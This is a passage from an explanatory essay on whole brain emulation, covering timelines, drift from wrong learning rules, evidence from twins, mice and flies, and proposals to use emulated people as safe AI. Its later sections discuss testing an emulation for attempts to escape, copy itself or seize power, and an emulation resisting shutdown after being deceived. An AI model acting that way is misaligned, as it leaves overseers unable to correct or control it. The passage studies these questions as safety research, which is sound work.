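Schons, who led the 2025 report, made the most specific recent forecast in 2026. He expects that researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

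He describes these figures as optimistic. He says the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The latest date in that range is close to 2100. His budget for a human emulation is lower than his estimate of $100 billion for a human connectome at present prices, so it depends on scanning becoming much cheaper over the next two decades.

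Each stage also depends on the one before it. If emulations of the small brain, the mouse brain and the human brain each had a 70% chance of arriving on schedule, given that the previous one had, the chance of a human emulation by the late 2040s would be 34%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why the whole schedule can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust's report estimated that a mouse connectome could take up to 17 years, and Schons writes that human emulation seemed absurd to him at the time. He now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcoding and PATHFINDER could make it possible to produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. These advances help map the brain's wiring but do much less for recording its activity, which he expects to remain infeasible for whole mammal brains in the near term.

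Funding and staffing could bring the dates forward or push them back. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps but doubts the whole process will speed up as much, because fixing, staining and expanding tissue takes time however good the software is.

His forecast is for a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. Such a model might think and behave like a human being without being a copy of anyone. He gives no date for an emulation that keeps a particular person's memories and personality, which he considers more speculative.

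## An emulated person over time: wrong learning rules and unfamiliar inputs

Even if researchers solve the scanning and recording problems, an emulation of a particular person could change over time in ways its makers did not intend. In its first minute it might recognise the person's friends, speak as the person would and pass every test. Its later behaviour could still go wrong because its synapses follow the wrong learning rules, or because they follow the right rules in response to experiences no human has had.

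### Brain changes from milliseconds to weeks

Engineers usually train an artificial neural network first and keep its weights fixed while people use it. A brain has no such division. It learns all the time, through processes that run at very different speeds:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons combine their inputs and fire |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after use |
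| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength lastingly |
| Hours to days | Cells make proteins that stabilise these changes, partly during sleep |
| Days to weeks | New synapses form and old ones disappear |

The slower processes depend on more complicated chemistry, and researchers understand them less well. A frozen-weight emulation has the first process and perhaps the second, so it might behave normally for seconds or minutes.

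Most models reproduce behaviours that last only seconds, such as feeding reflexes and walking, so they leave out the slower processes. Modelling plasticity would also take more computer memory and require rules that nobody fully knows. Zanichelli and colleagues describe even their long report as only a glimpse of the subject.

Researchers have learning rules that match laboratory experiments in which they stimulate a synapse in a fixed pattern. They don't know whether the same rules hold for the irregular activity of a brain in daily life. To find out, they would have to measure the same synapses before and after hours or days of normal activity. Electron microscopes capture only one moment, because the tissue is dead. In living mice, light microscopes can follow some synapses near the brain's surface for weeks, but they reveal little of the chemistry inside. Recordings of neural activity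 are also short. Zanichelli and colleagues find that in every species they cover, the recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and preserve batches at different times to see how the cells change. Covering 1,000 cell types, 10 chemical conditions, 100 patterns of input and 10 durations would take 10 million measurements. A rough estimate for a large automated laboratory is $30 to $100 per measurement, or $300 million to $1 billion in total. The neurons would still lack the surroundings they have in a brain.

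*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) argues that modellers need to understand in detail how synapses form and disappear before they can decide what to simplify. It suggests that efficient algorithms could reproduce the statistics of the changing connections. That might be enough for a model of a typical brain, but in an emulated person an algorithm could keep the right number of synapses and still delete the ones that held a memory.

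### How a wrong rule can pass an early test

The weights of an emulation after n steps are

w(n) = w(0) + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Here w(0) is the set of weights from the scan, and each L is the change that the learning rule makes in one step. At first the changes are small, so nearly all of the emulation's behaviour depends on the scan. A test in the first minute therefore checks w(0) and reveals very little about L.

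For example, suppose that each time two neurons fire together, the real synapse between them grows by 0.1% of the gap between its current strength and its maximum. The modeller has assumed that it grows by 0.1% of the maximum each time until it reaches the maximum. The real and emulated synapses both start at zero.

| Times fired together | Real synapse | Model synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.8% of maximum | 6.0% of maximum |
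| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100% |

Laboratory experiments often use about 60 pairings, at which point ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. At one pairing a second, the model synapse reaches its maximum strength in 17 minutes. After that, a connection used 1,000 times is as strong in the model as one used 3,000 times, while in the real brain their strengths still differ. The numbers are invented, but modellers do use both kinds of rule.

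Small errors matter more if they push in the same direction. If a faulty rule made a group of synapses 0.1% too strong each day, they would be 44% too strong after a year. Random daily errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 2%. Real brains have slow processes that return activity to a normal level. These could limit the damage in an emulation, but only if the modellers included them and got them roughly right.

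### Drugs, lost sleep and gene variants

Nobody has observed a human mind with the wrong learning rules, so one argument about emulation is based on a comparison with people whose brain chemistry is altered. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotions and personality. The usual examples are antidepressants, sedatives, sleep loss and a variant of the COMT gene, though the medical evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

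Antidepressants support the comparison fairly well. In a 2009 trial, Tang and colleagues gave depressed patients either paroxetine, which raises serotonin levels at synapses, or a placebo. Patients on the drug became less neurotic and more outgoing, and the improvement in their depression did not fully explain the change. But all the patients were depressed, so the trial doesn't show that the drug would change a healthy person's personality as much.

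Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories. Doctors give one of them, midazolam, before unpleasant procedures partly because patients then remember little. These drugs work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effect on memory shows that an error in fast signalling can disrupt learning. It does not show that the learning rules themselves are especially delicate.

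In 2021, Newbury and colleagues combined decades of experiments and found that losing sleep before learning reduced later memory by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Losing sleep after learning, when the brain should be storing the new memories, reduced it by only about 0.3, so the claim that sleep loss profoundly impairs memory storage is too strong. But these experiments usually covered a night or so, and they can't show what would happen to an emulation built without sleep.

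The COMT example is the weakest. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a common variant changes one of the enzyme's amino acids. Early studies linked the variant to differences in reasoning and attention. In 2008, Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò pooled the available studies and found little or no association between the variant and scores on most cognitive tests, and the one reliable difference was less than one IQ point.

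Drugs for Parkinson's disease are a better example of how chemistry can change what a person wants. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. The study was a survey at one point in time, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the problem often eases when doctors reduce the dose. Dopamine helps the brain learn which actions are rewarding, so an emulation with too strong a dopamine signal might pass a memory test and later start gambling compulsively.

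The argument also assumes that fast signalling tolerates errors better than learning does, because people who lose large parts of their brains can often still think and speak. But losing one region is different from having a small fault in every region. Mutations in a single sodium-channel gene, SCN1A, can cause a severe form of epilepsy. Modelling one type of channel slightly wrong throughout the brain could cause a similar failure in an emulation.

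These cases make it plausible that a small chemical error could change an emulation's personality or motives. The change could be larger than in these patients, who all had living brains with most of their regulation intact. An emulation might have hundreds of errors at once and enter states that no living brain could reach. Doctors can stop a drug, but the makers of an emulation would have to find out which rule was wrong before they could fix it.

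### Filling the gaps with machine learning

If researchers can't measure the learning rules, they could try giving each model synapse an adjustable rule and tuning the rules until the whole emulation performed well or imitated the person closely. Some opponents of emulation research argue that this would undermine the hope that an emulation would inherit human values.

The argument starts from the fact that many different learning rules can make a network competent, but few of them are likely to match the human one. Engineers can easily measure whether an emulation solves a problem, but it is much harder to measure whether it would learn the same lesson from a betrayal or an act of kindness as the original person. Training therefore improves ability faster than resemblance to that person. Imitating the person's recorded behaviour helps, but different minds can produce the same record, as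 with the language model trained on a diary.

An emulation with the wrong learning rules might seem human for, say, 30 seconds, while its behaviour still came from the scanned weights. But it would store later experiences in an inhuman way. Over weeks or years, these new memories and habits would affect more of its decisions, and the mind could become steadily more alien. Nobody has built such a system or measured how fast it would drift.

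The best reply is that researchers could use machine learning to predict how real synapses change, rather than to optimise performance. They would train a rule on measurements from animals, then test it on synapses left out of the training data. Any difference between the trained rule and the biological one would be a copying error, which more data could reduce. This approach would extend the plan by Zanichelli and colleagues to predict neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules. The simulated zebrafish gives it some support, because the automated search did much better once it had the wiring.

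Researchers could then test this approach over a whole life before trying to emulate a human. Laboratory mice live for about two years, so researchers could compare how real and emulated mice learn from youth to old age.

The reply is convincing about what researchers should do, but the data do not exist yet. In 2021, Holler and colleagues showed that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. That helps researchers set w(0), but not predict how the strength will change over the next week. Even a rule that worked for two years in mice might fail in a person, who accumulates memories over decades. Until researchers have measured slow changes, they will be tempted to fill the gaps by training on performance, and the opponents' objection applies to that.

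Another way to prevent drift is to restore the emulation to its saved starting state every minute or every day. This would keep errors in learning from building up, but it would also erase whatever the emulation had learned. An emulation that restarted every minute could do only very short tasks, many of which existing language models already do at far lower cost.

### Twins, mice and flies

Even with perfect learning rules, an emulation would learn from different experiences than the original. Identical twins are the usual evidence for how far similar minds can diverge. In 1990, Bouchard and colleagues reported that the personality questionnaire scores of identical twins raised apart correlated at about 0.5, almost the same as for identical twins raised together.

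If two people's scores correlate at r, the typical difference between them is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between two strangers. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 71%, although part of the difference comes from the questionnaire's imprecision. Identical twins therefore differ a good deal, but being raised in separate families does not seem to increase the difference much. This is mildly reassuring for emulation, but all of these twins had human bodies and grew up in human families.

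Researchers can control an animal's genes and surroundings more closely. In 2013, Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes, and tracked them for three months. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the study with explanations. Each mouse carried a chip that 20 antennas could detect. The researchers calculated its roaming entropy, which in its basic form is

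H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of its time that the mouse spent near antenna i. A mouse that never left one antenna would score zero, and a mouse that divided its time equally among all 20 would get the highest score.

The variance between the mice's scores grew 22-fold, but this overstates how much the mice diverged, because the researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods. If every mouse had kept the same habits, its total would have been four times its first score, and the variance would still have grown 16-fold (4²).

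There is still evidence of real change, because a mouse's score in the first period did not reliably predict how fast its total grew. If the later habits were unrelated to the first ones and then stayed constant, a 22-fold increase in the total would mean that the variance within each later period was about 2.3 times that of the first. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids the problem by using separate averages for four three-week blocks. Its 38 mice also grew more different from one another. Some kept exploring widely for all 12 weeks, while others gradually explored less.

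In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The number of times the antennas detected a mouse, a measure of its overall activity, did not correlate significantly with the number of new neurons. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open how far the new neurons cause individual differences. Exploring could also cause more neurons to grow.

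These mice had nearly identical genes but did not start with identical brains. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that differences in mothers' care are associated with differences in their pups' behaviour and formation of new neurons, even without genetic diversity. Freund and colleagues took their mice from as many litters as possible, so the animals may already have differed when they entered the enclosure. A complex environment also increases individual differences in only some traits, as Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) found in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* when they compared 40 mice in such an enclosure with 40 in standard cages.

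A fruit fly experiment that Gerit Linneweber and colleagues published in 2020 gives clearer evidence about wiring. Each fly walked back and forth between two black stripes that it could not reach. Some flies walked nearly straight and others wandered. A fly's scores on different days correlated at 0.74 to 0.77, so the difference was stable. Inbred flies varied as much as others, and flies bred from the straightest walkers behaved no differently from flies bred from those that wandered most.

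The team then tested 103 flies and mapped a group of neurons that connect each side of the brain to the visual system on the opposite side. The number of these connections differs between left and right, partly because of chance during development. Flies with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between asymmetry and wandering was −0.67, so the wiring accounted for about 45% of the variation in wandering.

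The researchers compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, which gives 1,332 pairs, and picking the strongest correlation may exaggerate its size. But they also tested whether the connection was causal. When they silenced these neurons, the correlation disappeared. When they covered one eye, which made the visual input lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

The fly and mouse experiments bear on different problems for an emulation. The flies differed because of wiring that formed before the test and stayed the same in adulthood. Giving every emulated fly the average wiring would be a copying error that erased much of this individuality. The mouse results fit the idea that different experiences drive animals apart, but nobody mapped the mice's wiring beforehand, so the results can't separate the effects of experience from differences that already existed. The twin studies can't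 separate them either. In TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, Linneweber suggests that chance in brain development might explain some of the differences between identical twins raised together.

In *Individual, but not population asymmetries, are modulated by social environment and genotype*, Versace, Caffini and colleagues (2020) tested flies alone and in pairs, and found that an individual's bias towards one side varied with its social situation. Testing an emulation only on its own might likewise miss differences that would appear in a group.

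### Isolation and a missing body

An emulation might receive much less sensory input than a person. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and cuffs over their hands. Few stayed longer than two or three days, and many had hallucinations.

Expectations may have caused some of these effects. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe put 20 people in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. The half who had signed a release form and received a "panic button" showed more of the supposed symptoms of sensory deprivation. An emulated person who expected to lose their mind might react similarly.

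Longer isolation may alter the brain physically. In 2019, Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after 14 months at an Antarctic station. The part of the hippocampus where new neurons may form had shrunk by about 7%. The sample was very small, the participants had each other for company, and cold, darkness or monotony could have contributed. Applying the result to an emulation is an extrapolation, and it depends on whether the emulation includes the processes that shrink a brain.

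People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, are a more encouraging comparison. In a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 patients described themselves as happy, though patients who were doing badly may have been less likely to answer. The survey suggests that a person can cope with losing nearly all movement, but these patients could still hear and usually feel their bodies, and they still had a heartbeat and hormones.

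No human case shows what would happen if all those signals stopped at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation's inputs should include hormones and other chemical signals from the body as well as light and sound. Its makers would therefore have to model much of the body too. If the simulated stomach never signalled that it was full, for example, an accurate copy of the brain might feel hungry all the time and learn to organise its day around food.

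### Running faster and making copies

An emulated person whose virtual surroundings ran at the same speed as they did would notice nothing unusual until they dealt with the outside world. At five times normal speed, which a large computer cluster might manage, a friend's 10-second reply would seem to take 50 seconds, and weekly visits would seem five weeks apart. Running the emulation faster would therefore make the person lonelier, unless they had company at the same speed.

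A slow emulation would have the opposite problem. At the slowest speed of the Fudan network, 119 times slower than real time, a three-second sentence would last only 25 milliseconds for the emulated person. Software could record the sentence and play it back slowly, but the person could not have a normal conversation. Psychologists have studied isolation and delays in communication, but no one has lived for years at a different speed from everyone else.

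Copying is further still from human experience. Two copies of a person would remember the same marriage and expect to return to the same home and job, and at most one could do so without conflict. We can only speculate about how they would react. Twins offer little guidance because they grow up knowing about each other, whereas each copy would remember being the only one.

Copies would, however, allow an experiment that is impossible with twins or mice. Researchers could start with an emulated animal that can learn, and run 20 copies through the same month with different random noise in their neurons. They could give another 20 copies different experiences as well as different noise. Differences within the first group would come from noise, and any additional differences in the second would come mainly from experience. But if the learning rule was wrong, all 40 copies would share the error,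 so researchers would still have to compare them with real animals over the same month to detect it.

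## The proposal to use an emulated person as a safe AI

Some AI safety researchers would like an emulated person to do the work of an artificial system. Developers have to give an AI its goals, and they have no reliable way to do this for a system more capable than themselves. A copied person would already have human goals. Researchers call an AI aligned if its goals fit human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, describes emulations as aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains".

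### The case for copying a person

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gives three arguments for the strategy, adapted from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An emulation would probably have motives like those of the brain it copies, whereas the goals of other advanced AI systems, if they have any, are unclear. People also have long experience of human minds, so they might understand an emulation better and prevent unintended behaviour. Finally, researchers would very likely emulate worms and other simple animals before people, which would give society some warning.

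Supporters only have to show that a person of known good character is a safer choice than a trained system whose goals might be anything that scored well in training. *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of Oxford University argued that a successful emulation should share the values of biological humans, so nobody would have to specify them. Participants at the same workshop hoped that emulations would be "aligned by default" and have superhuman abilities.

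Those abilities would come from speed and numbers. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* is a written discussion with David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, Anders Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart. The discussion's host notes that people usually propose to slow AI down or to make safety researchers more productive. Emulation would allow a third option, running the researchers faster. Ten emulated researchers at five times normal speed could do 50 person-years of work in a year.

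### Dalrymple's plan for human uploads

Dalrymple called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that, with unlimited funding, might produce human uploads before 2040. Automated machines would slice a preserved brain, and many microscopes would scan the pieces in parallel. He favours expansion microscopy because fluorescent labels can show which receptors each synapse has. AI would estimate the properties that the images don't show.

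To test the method, researchers would grow organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue. They would record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan behaved the same way.

The discussion includes an argument that a scan of this kind could be nearly enough. People react in a fraction of a second, so each neuron must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes. Fast thought therefore depends on membranes and synapses, and a model could ignore most of the cell's interior.

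However, membranes contain many kinds of protein, and the model needs the density of each. One participant estimated about a 70% chance that these proteins would block the plan, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would block it.

The argument also covers only fast thought, not the slower chemistry of learning. The roundworm's fast-acting peptides are a counterexample even over short times, although nobody knows how much such signals matter in a human brain.

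Organoids are also a limited test because they have no memories or skills, so a matching pattern of activity can't show that a person's memories would survive the process. Another worry in the discussion is that researchers might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. The crab's stomach circuit shows how easily that could happen.

### Whether the motives survive copying

If a person's motives depend on the physical state of their brain, a perfect copy would start with the same motives, but an imperfect one might not. Judging by the effects of the Parkinson's drugs, a wrong dopamine signal could remove the self-control that made the person trustworthy while leaving their memories intact.

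Choosing a trustworthy person also requires emulating that particular person, whereas Schons's forecast for Asimov Press is about a generic human brain. Nobody would know a generic brain's character in advance, because it would have no past. Averaging the brains of a thousand honest people would not necessarily produce an honest mind, or even a coherent one. The makers of a generic brain would have to adjust it until it behaved acceptably, so its motives would come partly from their adjustments, as a trained AI's do.

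Another problem with copying a particular person is that every method detailed enough to map the synapses destroys the brain. A respected scientist would have to die for the project or be scanned after a natural death, when age or illness might already have damaged the brain. Few people would volunteer while healthy, and those who did might be unusual in ways that matter.

### Whether human motives are safe in an emulation

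Mineault and colleagues consider copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi. They say that the choice raises difficult questions about identity and values, and that great intelligence does not guarantee ethical behaviour.

A person's good record is also evidence only of how they behave under the conditions in which they earned it. Everyone we trust today needs other people, can be in only one place, risks punishment and will eventually die. An emulation might escape all these limits. 80,000 Hours likewise doubts that human motives would stay the same in such an alien environment, and notes that people can already be selfish and cruel.

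Copying weakens another protection, which is that people can check each other. Suppose that one trusted candidate in 20 would abuse great power. For such people to control a committee of nine unrelated members, they would need at least five of the seats. The probability is

P = Σ C(9, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of being untrustworthy. If a committee consists of nine unrelated people whose characters are independent, the probability that most of them are untrustworthy is about 1 in 30,000. If it consists of nine copies of one candidate, the probability is 1 in 20, because all nine share the same character. In reality, unrelated people can corrupt one another and copies can grow apart, so the difference between the two probabilities would be smaller. Developers could also copy nine different people, but they would need nine successful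 scans.

Competition could change the population even if no individual's values changed. At the 2023 workshop, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that cheap emulations would mostly be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. Employers would select for output. If 99% of emulations insisted on careful safety checks and 1% skipped them, and the careless group grew by 10% more in each round of copying, it would be the majority after 49 rounds, or in less than a year at one round a week. Avramidou's talk raised the same problem in terms of natural selection, though she suggested that people could shape the environment to favour cooperation.

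Evidence about how people behave would apply even less to an emulation that modified itself. Some supporters hope to start with a good person and gradually make the copy more intelligent until it is superhuman. But small changes in brain chemistry already alter personality, and nobody has seen how a much bigger change, such as a large increase in intelligence, would affect someone's values.

Someone else might alter the emulation. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk depends heavily on computer security. A thief could copy a stolen emulation and edit the copies until one cooperated.

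Supporters can reply that societies already restrain powerful people. Developers could forbid emulations from editing themselves, limit their speed and number, and require them to work under supervision. These rules would make emulations safer, but would remove most of their advantages over the original people, who are much cheaper to employ.

### Understanding an emulation without a theory of the brain

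If researchers copied a brain without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped, they would have a working mind but could not explain why it chose one action over another. This weakens the claim that an emulation would be easier to understand than a trained network.

People could use ordinary psychology to understand the emulation. They could talk to it, recognise anger or fear, and make reasonable guesses about what it wanted. A trained network can also talk, but its words may relate to the causes of its behaviour very differently from the way a person's do. Neuroscientists would also know roughly what many regions and chemicals in the emulation do, whereas nobody knows in advance what the parts of a newly trained network do.

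Familiarity with human psychology is a poor defence against deception, though. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Familiar failures are easier to imagine than alien ones, but people still miss them in colleagues and leaders they have known for years.

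A theory of the brain might follow soon after the first emulations, because researchers could inspect them directly. In a talk at the 2024 workshop that Rao summarises, Patrick Mineault pointed out that researchers can observe every part of a virtual brain, repeat an experiment exactly and remove any component to see what changes. They can't do any of this in a living person.

Researchers have been doing all of these experiments on trained networks for years. An emulation would be harder to analyse in at least one respect, because its synapses would keep changing as it learned. An explanation of how it made a decision might be out of date within days. Mineault and colleagues suggest that methods for interpreting AI could eventually help people understand and steer detailed brain models, but they call this speculative.

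An emulation is thus easier to understand than a trained network in everyday terms, but probably not in mechanical terms. Everyday understanding might be enough if the emulation is a colleague with limited powers. It is less reassuring if the emulation runs critical systems, because it might understand human psychology better than anyone else involved.

### A safe AI with interests of its own

Before giving an AI much power, developers would want to test it, correct it and be able to shut it down. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that these measures could easily wrong an AI that deserves moral consideration. They illustrate the problem with Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

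Emma starts out confused, and the company adjusts her until she can think coherently. It then places her in virtual situations designed to reveal what she wants. Sometimes she believes she has escaped into the real world and has a chance to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, alters her simulated brain and tests her again.

Some of the alterations make her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Others make her avoid reflecting on her own values. The company also often resets her to a state in which she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday, because she works best in that state.

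Few people would accept this treatment of a human being. Bradley and Saad list ten ethical challenges the company would have to overcome, drawing on common judgements about wrongs such as destroying someone, deceiving them or making them suffer. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but see a strong presumption against creating such systems until people have solved these problems.

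The scale of the scenario is fanciful. Emma lives through about 10 million years in under two years, which at five times normal speed would take about a million copies running at once. Bradley and Saad say they are not predicting how a typical emulation would be treated, and their argument requires only that one subject suffer one serious wrong.

This is a particular problem for the proposal because the safety case and the moral claim both depend on how faithful the copy is. A copy faithful enough to have human motives is probably faithful enough to have human interests too, and there is less reason to expect a copy that is too crude to suffer to care about people.

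The tests might harm nobody if software cannot be conscious. Integrated information theory, a leading but much disputed theory of consciousness, implies that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it ran a perfect model of a brain. But developers could not settle the matter by asking the emulation, because a faithful copy of a conscious person would insist that it was conscious either way. The philosopher Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans.

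Consent is a better but incomplete answer. A volunteer could agree before the scan to let the developers test the copy. But the copy might change its mind once it was being tested, and people in medical trials are allowed to do that. And a test of whether the copy would seize power only works if it doesn't know it is being tested.

Respecting the emulation's interests would leave the developers with less evidence that it is safe. To show with 95% confidence that it betrays people in fewer than 1 in 100,000 situations, they would need about 300,000 fair tests without a failure. If each test lasted an hour, one emulation would live through 34 years of staged temptations, or many copies would share them. Stopping after 300 tests would be kinder, but it could rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

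Shutting an emulation down raises the same conflict. The developers could save its state and pause it, which is less drastic than deleting it, and promise to restart it later, but the emulation might not trust that promise. A person who discovered that their employers had deceived them and erased their memories would have an ordinary human reason to resist, so harsh safety measures could damage the goodwill that the developers wanted to copy.

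### Whether emulation can arrive in time

A safe emulation could guide the development of advanced AI only if it arrived first. The 2023 workshop report says the strategy can work only if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is not very close. The strategy also needs a concerted effort to speed up emulation considerably without creating other serious risks.

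Published forecasts for emulation differ by decades:

| Forecaster | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McIntyre, speaking at the 2023 workshop | An uploaded human brain | Possibly within five years |
| Dalrymple | Human uploads | Before 2040, with unlimited funding |
| Participants at the 2024 workshop | A high-fidelity human emulation | About 10 years, for $2 billion to $4 billion |
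| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The three earlier dates come from meetings of people who work on or fund emulation or related technology. McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and researchers have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay from 2026, compares these dates with a forecast for AI. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, which would be between about 2031 and 2036. That is more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. The conclusion that AGI will come first depends on one person's judgement. If AGI took until the 2050s, emulation might come first.

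AGI could also speed up emulation, but some steps would still take months. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and microscopes have to scan real tissue. The essay estimates 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons compute and learn, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months for the human scan. If these steps had to happen one after another, they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The calculations are rough, and the author used Claude, an AI system, for many of them.

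This timetable also undermines the argument that emulation would give the world plenty of warning. Emulations of worms, mice and people would still arrive in that order, but the gap between the first emulated mouse and the first emulated person could shrink from a decade or more to a few months.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) describes an earlier workshop at which 16 researchers and specialists considered how useful emulation and other brain technologies might be for alignment. They spent two hours sorting their ideas into six groups, including emulation, studying how humans form values, enhancing people's abilities, and using brain-computer interfaces to train AI. They then ranked the groups by likely impact on alignment, feasibility, development time and cost.

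The participants judged that the approaches with the greatest potential impact were also the least feasible and the slowest. They agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain. The impact ranking assumed that each approach would succeed and ignored when it would arrive, so a high rank did not mean an approach was a good investment.

The exercise is weak evidence in any case. People chose which ranking to work on, and nobody chose cost, so the organisers did that ranking themselves. With only six items, two rankings must agree very closely before chance is an unlikely explanation.

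### What an emulated worker would cost

At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI. The 2026 essay suggests that it would cost far more. A human emulation might need 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip. If it ran at one to five times normal speed, each hour of the emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring one.

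The cost gap with existing AI is much larger. At the prices the essay uses, a language model can write a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents. A person might need four hours, which would cost $32,000 in an emulation running at five times normal speed. This assumes the model does the work equally well, which will be true of some tasks and not others. On the others, the emulation's work would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of times more than the model's to justify the price.

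Cost also limits the number of trusted emulations. According to a forecast cited in the essay, the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will be equivalent to 40 million H100s. One per cent of that could run 20 emulations, which at five times normal speed would do the work of about 100 people. A government or company could hire 100 biological people far more cheaply, though the emulations might be worthwhile if they were uniquely trustworthy.

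Cheaper methods might change these figures. Developers could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but that network would be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation, and it might lose the motives that justified the project. A single emulation might also help researchers study human values, though the essay's author doubts that it would reveal much that they couldn't learn more cheaply from living people and language models.

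### What a pause or more money would change

A long international pause in AI development would give emulation time to catch up. The Emma scenario assumes such a pause. After AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s, governments ban systems above a certain level, and emulation researchers have until 2080 to finish their work. A purpose-built AI would be cheaper, but that hardly matters if nobody is allowed to build one.

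Spending money on emulation now would still help only if the pause lasted roughly as long as the remaining work. If it ended much sooner, emulation would be late anyway, and if it lasted for decades, emulation would arrive without the extra money. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation needs T months, and early funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately

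V = h · Δ · e^(−hT)

V is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The essay assumes that emulation would take 12 months with AGI's help and that $100 million spent beforehand would save 0.3 months. The maximum is then 0.9%, but the author uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

The author also gives a 1% chance that a suitable pause happens and emulations turn out to be useful, and assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. The 1% is the least certain figure, and raising it to 20% would make the result 20 times as large.

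The author accepts that spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation forward substantially if it came before AGI, but considers such spending unlikely. Money could buy microscopes and pay for many experiments at once, but it could not make neurons mature faster or guarantee that researchers had measured the right molecules before they scanned a human brain.

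Arriving first might not reduce the total risk either. 80,000 Hours points out that emulations may be less capable than later forms of AI, so the world could have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of something more powerful. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from emulations, and a the later risk from AI once emulations are there to help. Emulation first is safer only if

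1 − (1 − e)(1 − a) < r

Suppose that r is 20% and that emulated researchers would reduce the later risk to 12%. The plan lowers the total risk only if emulations carry a risk below about 9%. If they carry a 10% risk, the total is 20.8%, slightly higher than the 20% risk without emulations. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* emphasises that unfinished emulation research could help developers build dangerous AI sooner, which this calculation leaves out.

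## The proposal to copy only parts of the brain's design

Mineault and colleagues prefer to copy selected properties of the brain, and do not recommend copying a whole person. Researchers would pick a property that would make AI safer, work out what produces it, and build that into an AI without the rest of the brain. Their main examples are robust perception and cooperation, which includes theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want).

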